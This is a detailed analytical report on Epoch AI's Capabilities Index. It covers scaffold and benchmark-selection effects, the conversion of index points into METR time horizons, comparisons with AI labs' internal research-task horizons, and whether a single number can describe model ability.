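Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro in two different scaffolds differ by 0.38 in log-odds. That gap would equal 1.8 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 4.8 points on one with WeirdML's. Other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the model's overall ECI, but much less so if a developer's models consistently ran in better scaffolds than rival models.

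Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include scores whether or not they are flattering, but it does not claim that they remove it. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

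Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such tuning by estimating every model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and once from ten that they don't. All the benchmarks dated from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units, or about 3 index points, higher on the reported set. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, with an average p-value of 0.22. The test therefore doesn't show that tuning occurred, but it doesn't rule out an effect of a few points.

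### Thin overlap

In the early mathematics data, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on Mock AIME, so they link the two benchmarks only weakly. Their scores clearly show that Mock AIME is harder, but they give only a poor estimate of how much harder. A rise from 1% to 2% could easily be due to chance, yet it changes the log-odds by 0.7, as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The distance between the two benchmarks on the index therefore depends mostly on other tests of intermediate difficulty.

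Ho and colleagues found that the overall results were similar when they included models with fewer scores, but more models then had implausibly high or low capability estimates. Epoch's current rule partly addresses this by requiring four informative scores per model, but those scores don't have to connect old benchmarks to new ones, or one subject to another.

Some of the published intervals show which models are poorly connected. In the September figures, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Claude Opus 4.1 has an ECI of 144.4, with an interval from 142.3 to 146.2. The two estimates are almost the same, but the top of Qwen3-Max's interval is high enough that it could plausibly belong with models released months later.

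Epoch treats cybersecurity separately because it has so few links to the other benchmarks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. For its Cyber ECI, Epoch adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the older least-squares fit, then estimates each model's capability from the cybersecurity scores alone. Epoch also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, which use subsets of the general benchmarks.

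### How much of the index is about agents

Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks, and *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a summary on another website, reports more than 50. The collection has probably grown since the 2025 paper, which lists 39 benchmarks in its tables but reports using 38 in the fit.

Ten of those 39 clearly test agents, in the sense that a model has to use tools or act over many steps:

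- **Software:** SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and GSO.
- **Computer use and office work:** OSWorld, OSUniverse and TheAgentCompany.
- **Research and cybersecurity:** DeepResearch Bench and Cybench.
- **Games:** BALROG and the Factorio Learning Environment.

WeirdML and the coding test Aider polyglot are borderline cases. METR's tasks are not on the list, so the index and METR's time horizons come from largely separate data.

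Ten of the 39 benchmarks, about a quarter, were agentic. All ten came out in April 2024 or later, and they make up nearly half of the 22 benchmarks released since then. If newer additions follow the same pattern, the agentic share has risen, though the older tests still connect models at the lower end of the scale. The index therefore compares a 2023 model with a 2026 model through a chain of benchmarks that begins with written questions and only later includes tool use.

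The agentic benchmarks also contribute different kinds of scores. SWE-bench Verified contributes the share of issues solved, BALROG the average progress through its games, and DeepResearch Bench the accuracy of citations in research reports. A model that cites its sources accurately gets credit on DeepResearch Bench even if the report as a whole is poor. The formula handles all these scores the same way.

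A model qualifies for the index with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on any four benchmarks, none of which has to be agentic. Two models with the same ECI may therefore have been scored on quite different kinds of work. The ECI also assigns its score to the model and, unlike the method of Ge and colleagues, has no separate term for the scaffold. For someone choosing an agent, the ECI is best used as a guide to the underlying model.

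### The latest scores

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174. This was the highest score so far, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. About a week later, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on the index.

The intervals on the September figures give a rough idea of how uncertain such scores are. They come from the older method, which refits the model to resampled data 500 times.

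| Model | ECI, September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals get wider as models' scores move away from GPT-5's. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 150. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scores close to it, is only about 2 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is more than 6 points wide. This is partly because the size of an index point depends on the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is uncertain. An error in that gap has a larger effect on scores further from 150. The strongest models also score in the informative middle range on fewer benchmarks.

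Claude Fable 5.2 is almost twice as far above GPT-5 as Claude Fable 5 was, so an interval of at least 6 points around 174 would not be surprising, though the Bayesian method and new benchmarks could have changed the interval widths. The four highest models in the September table were within 1.4 points of each other, and a few new results could easily change their order.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which model is ahead. If the index point is too long or too short, the error moves both models in the same direction, so the difference between them is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. To judge whether Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, readers need the interval for the difference, which Epoch could calculate from the same set of plausible solutions.

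GPT-6 Astra's score has also changed. It was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which compared it with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and 169 when Fable 5.2 overtook it. New test results, a refit or the change of method could each account for the 3-point increase. Fable 5.2 led by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate, so another 3-point revision could remove more than half of its lead.

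## Translating index points into hours of human work

The ECI has no natural unit, so we can't tell from Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra how much more work it can do. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring gaps in familiar steps, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they admit that people's impressions of these models are vague. Few could say what a system two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do. Their alternative is to convert capability scores into METR's time horizons, which are in hours and minutes.

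### How well the index predicts time horizons

Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon for these models, then used it to predict the horizons of the other 40%. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

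Most single benchmarks predicted METR's results less accurately than the index did. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though its software tasks are much like METR's. Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath with an R² of 0.97, but none of them had more than 13 models in common with METR's data.

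The index had an estimated 26 models, and the R² of 0.85 comes from only about ten held-out ones, so another random split could have given a noticeably different figure. Capability scores and time horizons have also both risen over the years, which would produce a good fit even if they measured rather different things. If the models were spread evenly between GPT-4 and GPT-5, an R² of 0.85 would mean that predicted horizons were typically off by a factor of about 1.6.

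METR's results don't appear to be part of the index. If they were, the fit would mean little. Epoch AI lists the horizons in its collection of benchmark results and, according to *METR Time Horizons*, takes them directly from METR. But the 2025 paper's benchmarks don't include them, and the index formula could not use a figure in minutes.

### The formula and its unit

The fitted line is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

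where C is the capability score on the paper's original scale. The result is in minutes. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 5.20 and the horizon is 181 minutes, or about 3 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. If the formula were in seconds, GPT-5's horizon would be 3 minutes, and if it were in hours, more than a week of nonstop work.

| Model | Capability score | Converted horizon | METR's original measurement |
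|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

These matches confirm the unit, but they are weak evidence of predictive power, since some of these models probably helped to determine the line.

One unit of C equals about 24 points on the public index. Each index point therefore multiplies the horizon by about 1.17, and a gain of 4.5 points doubles it. At the paper's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year, horizons double about every 4 months.

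Small errors in capability turn into large errors in hours. If GPT-5's capability score were wrong by 0.1, or about 2.4 index points, its converted horizon could be as low as 2 hours 5 minutes or as high as 4 hours 22 minutes. Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 converts to 21 hours, but its 90% interval, from 159.3 to 165.8, converts to a range from 13 to 35 hours. That range doesn't include any error in the line used for the conversion.

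An error in the slope matters more the further a model is from the middle of the data. Suppose the true slope is 10% lower than 3.69 and the line is correct at the midpoint between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The formula then overstates GPT-5's horizon by about 20% and the horizon of a model with an ECI of 174 by about 75%.

The conversion is most useful for models that METR has not tested but that score within the range of the models it has tested. A model with an ECI of 140 would get a predicted horizon of 38 minutes. The typical error is a factor of 1.6 either way, so its measured horizon would usually fall between 24 minutes and an hour.

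### Extending the line past GPT-5

The line is based on models up to about the level of GPT-5, and several newer models score far above that. The conversions below are approximate because they use Epoch's more recent index values, which come from later fits.

| Model | ECI | Converted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 21 hours |
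| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 57 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 124 hours |

The formula's estimates for the two Opus models are lower than METR's measurements, which Cotra puts at about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The formula's 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6 is still within METR's wide interval, though. One likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on coding than their overall capability scores predicted.

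The formula probably overestimates the horizons at the top of the table. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks, which is consistent with the 21 hours for Fable 5. But if GPT-6 Astra was among the models they tested, its converted horizon is at least twice the measured one.

Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes rose with unusually little improvement, which is a reason to expect such overestimates. In the formula, a tenfold increase in horizon always takes about 15 index points, but eight of the 17 models in a table of capability scores in the 2025 paper have converted horizons in that range. A line fitted largely to such models would be too steep for later ones. The Opus results point the other way, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

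Ho and colleagues extended the line much further, projecting a capability score of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks) by October 2028. They called the forecast naive because slower growth in computing power could slow progress and AI help with research could speed it up.

A score of 4.4 converts to about 1,920 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 24-hour days. The paper's forecast of 17 weeks can be reproduced only with 24-hour days and a score closer to 4.5. Reading those 17 weeks as 40-hour working weeks would understate the forecast about fourfold.

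### Converted horizons and work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons derived from the ECI for matched models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam's conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

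The two larger ratios look too high. Fable 5, the best model in Epoch's September figures, had a converted horizon of 21 hours at 50% success. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, that becomes about 4 hours at 80% success, which is 21 times OpenAI's figure and 28 times Google's. Reaching 26.7 hours would have required either a steeper conversion or an ECI of about 174, which no public model had until November.

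The smaller ratios are more plausible. They correspond to 80% horizons of a little over 6 hours, which the formula gives for a model with an ECI of about 165. Using METR's measurements instead of the index would hardly shrink the gap. A 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between METR's tasks and the companies' own work, rather than from converting the ECI to METR's horizons.

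### What OpenAI's figures imply

Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
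| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is reasonably close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's figure, less than half the ratio at 80%.

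The rate of growth also depends on the success level. Between March and October, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every 5 months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. This supports Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. However, the tasks in the table take at least two hours, so the 80% figures come from extending a curve drawn through two points far below that range. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also warned that its staff may now delegate different work than they did in March, so better agents may not explain all of the increase.

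### Why the internal horizons are so much shorter

METR's human times are for skilled people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in METR's comparison. OpenAI's estimates may be for someone who already knows the code. If so, its 2 hours 13 minutes would equal 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which includes the 27 hours METR measured. The difference in human times could then explain the whole gap at 50% success. At 80%, it would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

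Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for instance because the instructions leave out something essential or the experiment cannot work. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher often can't know this in advance. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To reach 80% overall, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, the impossible tasks reduce the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on every possible task to reach 80%.

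The rule about human intervention probably widens the gap too. METR's agents also work alone, but their instructions are meant to be complete. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in to clarify a request, change the plan or save time, even when the agent might have succeeded anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's figures up to August, reports that over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, counting assisted successes would raise the success rate for these tasks from 35% to more than 70%.

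In September, OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description and the figure of two hours without intervention can both be fair for the same agents.

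Success rates also vary with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. If the two kinds of task took people equally long, a slope of 0.6 would make the horizon for monitoring 16 times as long as the horizon for writing that code. A single internal horizon therefore depends heavily on the mix of work researchers delegate.

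Researchers' choices of which tasks to delegate could also make the internal horizon too long. They presumably hand over tasks they expect agents to manage, so agents would succeed less often across all research tasks of the same length. OpenAI could measure some of these effects by having outside engineers do a sample of the delegated tasks and record how long each took and which ones they could not complete.

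Google's published conclusions are about a different question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that humans remained involved even as some components became automated. This is consistent with short internal horizons, but it does not confirm a figure of 9 minutes, because agents could also handle long tasks without speeding up the whole process if computing power or human decisions were the bottleneck.

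### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to critics who argue that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model in the industry with work at OpenAI and Google. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matched models. The objection about impossible tasks is more serious, because even a modest share of them has a large effect at 80% success.

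Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasts, is among those who have used the ECI to extend METR's trend, and Naam links to one of those extrapolations. An earlier exchange about Claude Mythos, under one of Todd's newsletter posts, shows how an extra conversion can add uncertainty. Epoch had released no official score for the model, but outside estimates put it on the ECI trend. Anthropic's own version of the index, probably based on more benchmarks, showed about six months of progress in little more than two. A commenter replied that both figures came from Anthropic's data, and that Naam had simply converted them to the ECI scale for a chart.

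At 14 index points a year, the two readings of Mythos differ by 4 to 5 points, which the formula converts to a twofold difference in hours.

Another argument in the exchange was that AI will eventually do tasks no human can do, at which point its time horizon would have to be infinite. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon gives a finite number of hours for every score, so it can't represent this. But as participants noted, the argument doesn't show when horizons would start to rise faster than the line.

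## Whether one number can describe an agent's ability

The ECI, its conversion into hours and most of the IRT models described so far give each agent or model a single capability number. If that number is enough to describe ability, a model rated above another should beat it on every benchmark, apart from noise.

A single scale can account for unequal scores on different kinds of work by rating some tasks as harder than others. Taking the best result on each task, Krsteski and colleagues found average success of 97% on function calling, where an agent selects and calls software tools, and 57% on office workflows, so a single scale would rate the office tasks as harder. But if two models swap ranks from one benchmark to the next, a single scale can't explain it unless the differences are small enough to be chance.

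Analysts test whether one number can describe an agent's ability in three ways. They measure how far actual scores stray from those predicted using the single number. They use factor analysis or principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in scores. They also fit item response theory (IRT) models with several abilities per agent and check whether these predict scores better than a model with one ability.

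### How well one number fits

In the 2025 version of the index, the single number accounted for much of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The curves were fitted using these same scores, so this was an easier test than predicting results left out of the fit.

Some of the errors differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified itself, so a better scaffold probably doesn't explain Claude's result there. Ho and colleagues treat the pattern as weak evidence that developers optimise their models for different things.

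### Why the correlations are so high

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so subject matter makes fairly little difference. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

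Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes.

Two benchmarks correlate more strongly when the models in the sample vary more in general ability. Suppose performance on each benchmark is the sum of a general ability and a separate ability specific to that benchmark. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 across the sample and each specific ability has one of 4, the correlation between two benchmarks is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. Among models released within a few months of each other, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3, which would lower the correlation to 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, on the same benchmarks. A single number can therefore be excellent for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one but still be poor for choosing between two current models.

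Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time from real data. The data came from a leaderboard on which one organisation runs every model in the same way. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. That share fell to 59.6% after Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over release dates. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes real improvement from earlier to later models.

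Total scores can also rise together when benchmarks measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared correlations between total scores with patterns of answers to individual questions. The two analyses mostly agreed. In one of the exceptions, total scores on a test of social bias and a test of matching database records had a correlation of 0.57, but separate abilities explained the individual answers better than a shared one.

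### The "Claudiness" component

Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes his principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembles the ECI.

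The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave large positive weights to TheAgentCompany (office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (computer use) and the Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game). The large negative weights were on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues summarise this profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, but the positive weights suggest strength in agentic work more broadly. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

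Burnham filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have blurred differences between individual models. The component is still relevant to measuring agents because it separates agentic tasks from other tests on which equally capable models might do well.

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on tasks that developers have not trained for, a high index score would suggest good performance in the deep world and be only weak evidence of it in the contingent one. Burnham considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual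 benchmark that no developer had prepared for, though outsiders can't easily tell what was in a model's training data.

### How many dimensions the data support

Studies of language models differ on how many dimensions ability has. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an early analysis of 29 models found three factors, while a later one found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, along with a smaller mixed factor. The number found depends on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

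In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly sampled questions, fitted each structure, and tested its predictions on data left out of the fit. Accuracy in the table is how often a correct answer got a higher forecast than a wrong one, the same measure Ge and colleagues used.

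| Assumed abilities | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 90% |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 95% |
| A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 94% |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 73% |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark-specific ones | 95% |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark-specific ones | 77% |

The two structures with freely correlated abilities fitted the original data at least as well as the others but predicted new data much worse, a sign of overfitting. The structure with separate abilities predicted answers well but fitted the correlations between benchmarks worst. The structure with a general ability and a component specific to each benchmark did best overall, with the lowest average prediction error.

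The specific part could be a real skill or familiarity with a benchmark's question format. Under every structure, some questions also remained related in ways the abilities could not explain. The result may not carry over to agents, because the leaderboard consists of written questions and many of its entries are modified copies of a few base models.

If agent suites have the same structure, benchmark-specific ability will distort the links between them. A model used to link suites that is unusually good at one of them would shift the ratings of all models tested only on that suite, just as a badly run test does.

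Zhu's results show why a standard test can favour one dimension when others still help with prediction. The test keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to account for as much variation as 1.57 benchmarks, but it accounted for only 0.91, so the test supported only one dimension.

Zhu then left out each of four "economic" benchmarks in turn (GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two customer-service tests) and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would usually produce. It was slightly greater for the eight other benchmarks, so it wasn't limited to economic work. The improvement also depended on the prediction method. Methods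 based on decision trees were less accurate overall and did better with the single average.

### Four abilities, with people on the same scale

A four-ability Bayesian version of the ECI, built in 2026, includes human test-takers. Its formula is roughly

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + α₃C₃ + α₄C₄ − d).

Each test-taker has four abilities, C₁ to C₄. Each benchmark has four positive weights, α₁ to α₄, a difficulty d, and a score c that a test-taker would get by guessing alone. The human test-takers are groups ranging from average people to committees of domain experts.

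People and models find different things hard. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on VPCT, a visual test of simple physics, where many models do badly. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scores 94.6%. A single ability score would have to place these people above the models to explain the first result and below them to explain the second. The one-ability version built for comparison with Epoch's scores avoided this problem by dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy. This probably overstates the models' ability relative to people, who have their greatest advantage on those tests.

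The fit with four abilities produced the following axes, named after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best models in August 2026, in six of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP (biology and chemistry), GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
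| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC from AI2 | Below people, but no leading model has been tested |

The four-dimensional version predicted left-out scores far better than a single ability did. Part of this gain presumably comes from the human results, which a single ability can't fit, so the gain doesn't prove that describing models alone requires four dimensions.

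The axes also depend on added assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit them equally well. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation found two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and favored estimates that rated each new model in a family above its predecessor. Three axes did not give a stable answer even with these assumptions.

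The comparison between models and people is least certain on the agentic axis. The other four runs fit the scores just as well, but in them the human groups were on average 2.7 units lower on this axis, and models were about to overtake all of them. The human positions on this axis are based on only a handful of measurements, so testing more people on agentic tasks would improve the comparison most.

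Adding the abilities together also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is doubtful for agents, since one that programs well but can't read the screen will still fail a task that requires clicking the right button. An alternative model, in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, did not converge on a solution, so the data can't yet show which assumption is better.

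### How new benchmarks can reverse a ranking

If models have different strengths, their order on a single scale depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose model P is better at coding and model Q is better at science, mathematics and vision. Suppose also that all benchmarks have a difficulty of 0, a slope of 1 and equal noise, and that capability is the average of a model's log-odds. Q can then rank above P on one set of benchmarks and below it on a set with more coding.

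| | P's score | P's log-odds | Q's score | Q's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coding benchmark | 73% | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Science, mathematics and vision, each | 50% | 0 | 62% | 0.5 |

With one coding benchmark and three others, Q's capability is 1.5/4, or about 0.38, which is higher than P's 1/4, or 0.25. Adding a second coding benchmark with the same results raises P to 2/5, or 0.40, and lowers Q to 1.5/5, or 0.30. The order reverses even though neither model has changed and each model's new score matches its earlier coding score.

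Running more questions on each benchmark would not prevent this. The confidence intervals might not show it either, because a one-ability model treats P's coding advantage as noise that should average out as benchmarks are added. If the added benchmarks all test coding, the average moves towards coding ability instead.

The mix of benchmarks behind the ECI changes over time. The July 8 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to the benchmarks Epoch tracks, seven of which feed into the ECI. Epoch had added nine others to the tracked collection the month before, covering subjects such as agentic work, cybersecurity and research-level physics. Epoch could show how much the mix matters by publishing each model's rank with each category left out in turn. A lead that holds whichever category is left out is much better evidence of general superiority than one that disappears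 without the coding tests.

### A scale for agents alone

A score meant to show how well models work as agents could leave out written tests, which would make it narrower and easier to interpret. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a combined score from knowledge tests had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with success on a retail customer-service benchmark. The comparison covers 20 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

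An agentic scale could still mix different abilities. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one, but the dependence was much stronger for Terminal-Bench and GDPval than for the two customer-service tests. Across all 96 configurations, the economic benchmarks also correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) builds one scale from knowledge tests, one from agentic tests, and one from all the tests together. The combined scale correlates with the ECI at 0.95 across 118 models. The evidence on the two narrower scales is indirect. The paper measures how strongly each one predicts a model's share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models.

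| Scale | Estimated increase in share per standard deviation of capability | Combined scale, same sample |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | 12-fold | 16-fold |
| Agentic tests | 7-fold | 17-fold |

Half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter is programming, so one might have expected the agentic scale to do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker relationships to noise from the smaller number of tests in each narrower scale. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how often the two scales would rank a pair of models differently.

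The shortage of results is a serious obstacle. On Zhu's leaderboard, 409 configurations had scores on the nine most widely run benchmarks, but only 103 had scores on all three of the less common economic ones. In the collection of Krsteski and colleagues, ten of the 30 benchmarks have results from just five agents. If each result is equally noisy, a difficulty estimate based on five agents has about 4.5 times the error of one based on 100. Written tests are also cheap to run on old models, while many agentic suites are too hard for those models to score above zero.

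As a compromise, an agentic index could follow Epoch's Cyber ECI and use every benchmark to estimate difficulties and slopes, but only agentic scores to estimate capability. This would keep the links that written tests provide. But the difficulties would still come from a fit that assumes a single ability. If the models tested on a new agentic suite were better at agentic work than their general scores implied, the suite would look too easy, and the capability estimates for models tested on it later would be too low.

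## What an equal step on the scale means

A scale can rank every model correctly and still misstate the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, which would make it an interval scale. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether it starts at 100 or 140, and a steeper trend means faster progress.

In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that neither the index nor METR's time horizon supports this reading. Lewis accepts that both put models in roughly the right order, but disputes the size of the steps, and therefore whether these measures can show that AI progress has sped up.

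### How the curve sets the distances

The link function determines how far apart two benchmark scores are on the capability scale. On a logistic curve with slope 1, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2 units of capability, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as another 1.9.

Ho and colleagues also tried a different link function, in which the expected score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. With this function, the step from 88% to 98% is about a quarter as large as the step from 50% to 88%. Both functions fitted the benchmark data about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line.

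More data could in principle show which curve is right. Chess ratings, for example, switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But such curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where Lewis considers AI benchmark scores too noisy to distinguish them.

Lewis thinks the choice between such curves makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank removes all information about distances, yet the ranks still correlate at about 0.97 with the original values. Ranks still aren't a good measure of speed, because a developer that split one upgrade into a hundred small releases would appear to have made a hundred steps of progress.

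A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Suppose instead that each benchmark b has its own rising curve:

expected score = F_b(C).

We can stretch the capability scale with any increasing function g without changing any predicted score, if we replace each capability C with g(C) and each curve F_b(x) with F_b(g⁻¹(x)). Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well have capabilities of 1, 2 and 10, so the data determine only their order. Psychometricians use this weaker kind of model in Mokken scaling. Epoch's formula rules out such stretching because each benchmark's curve can shift and change slope but not shape.

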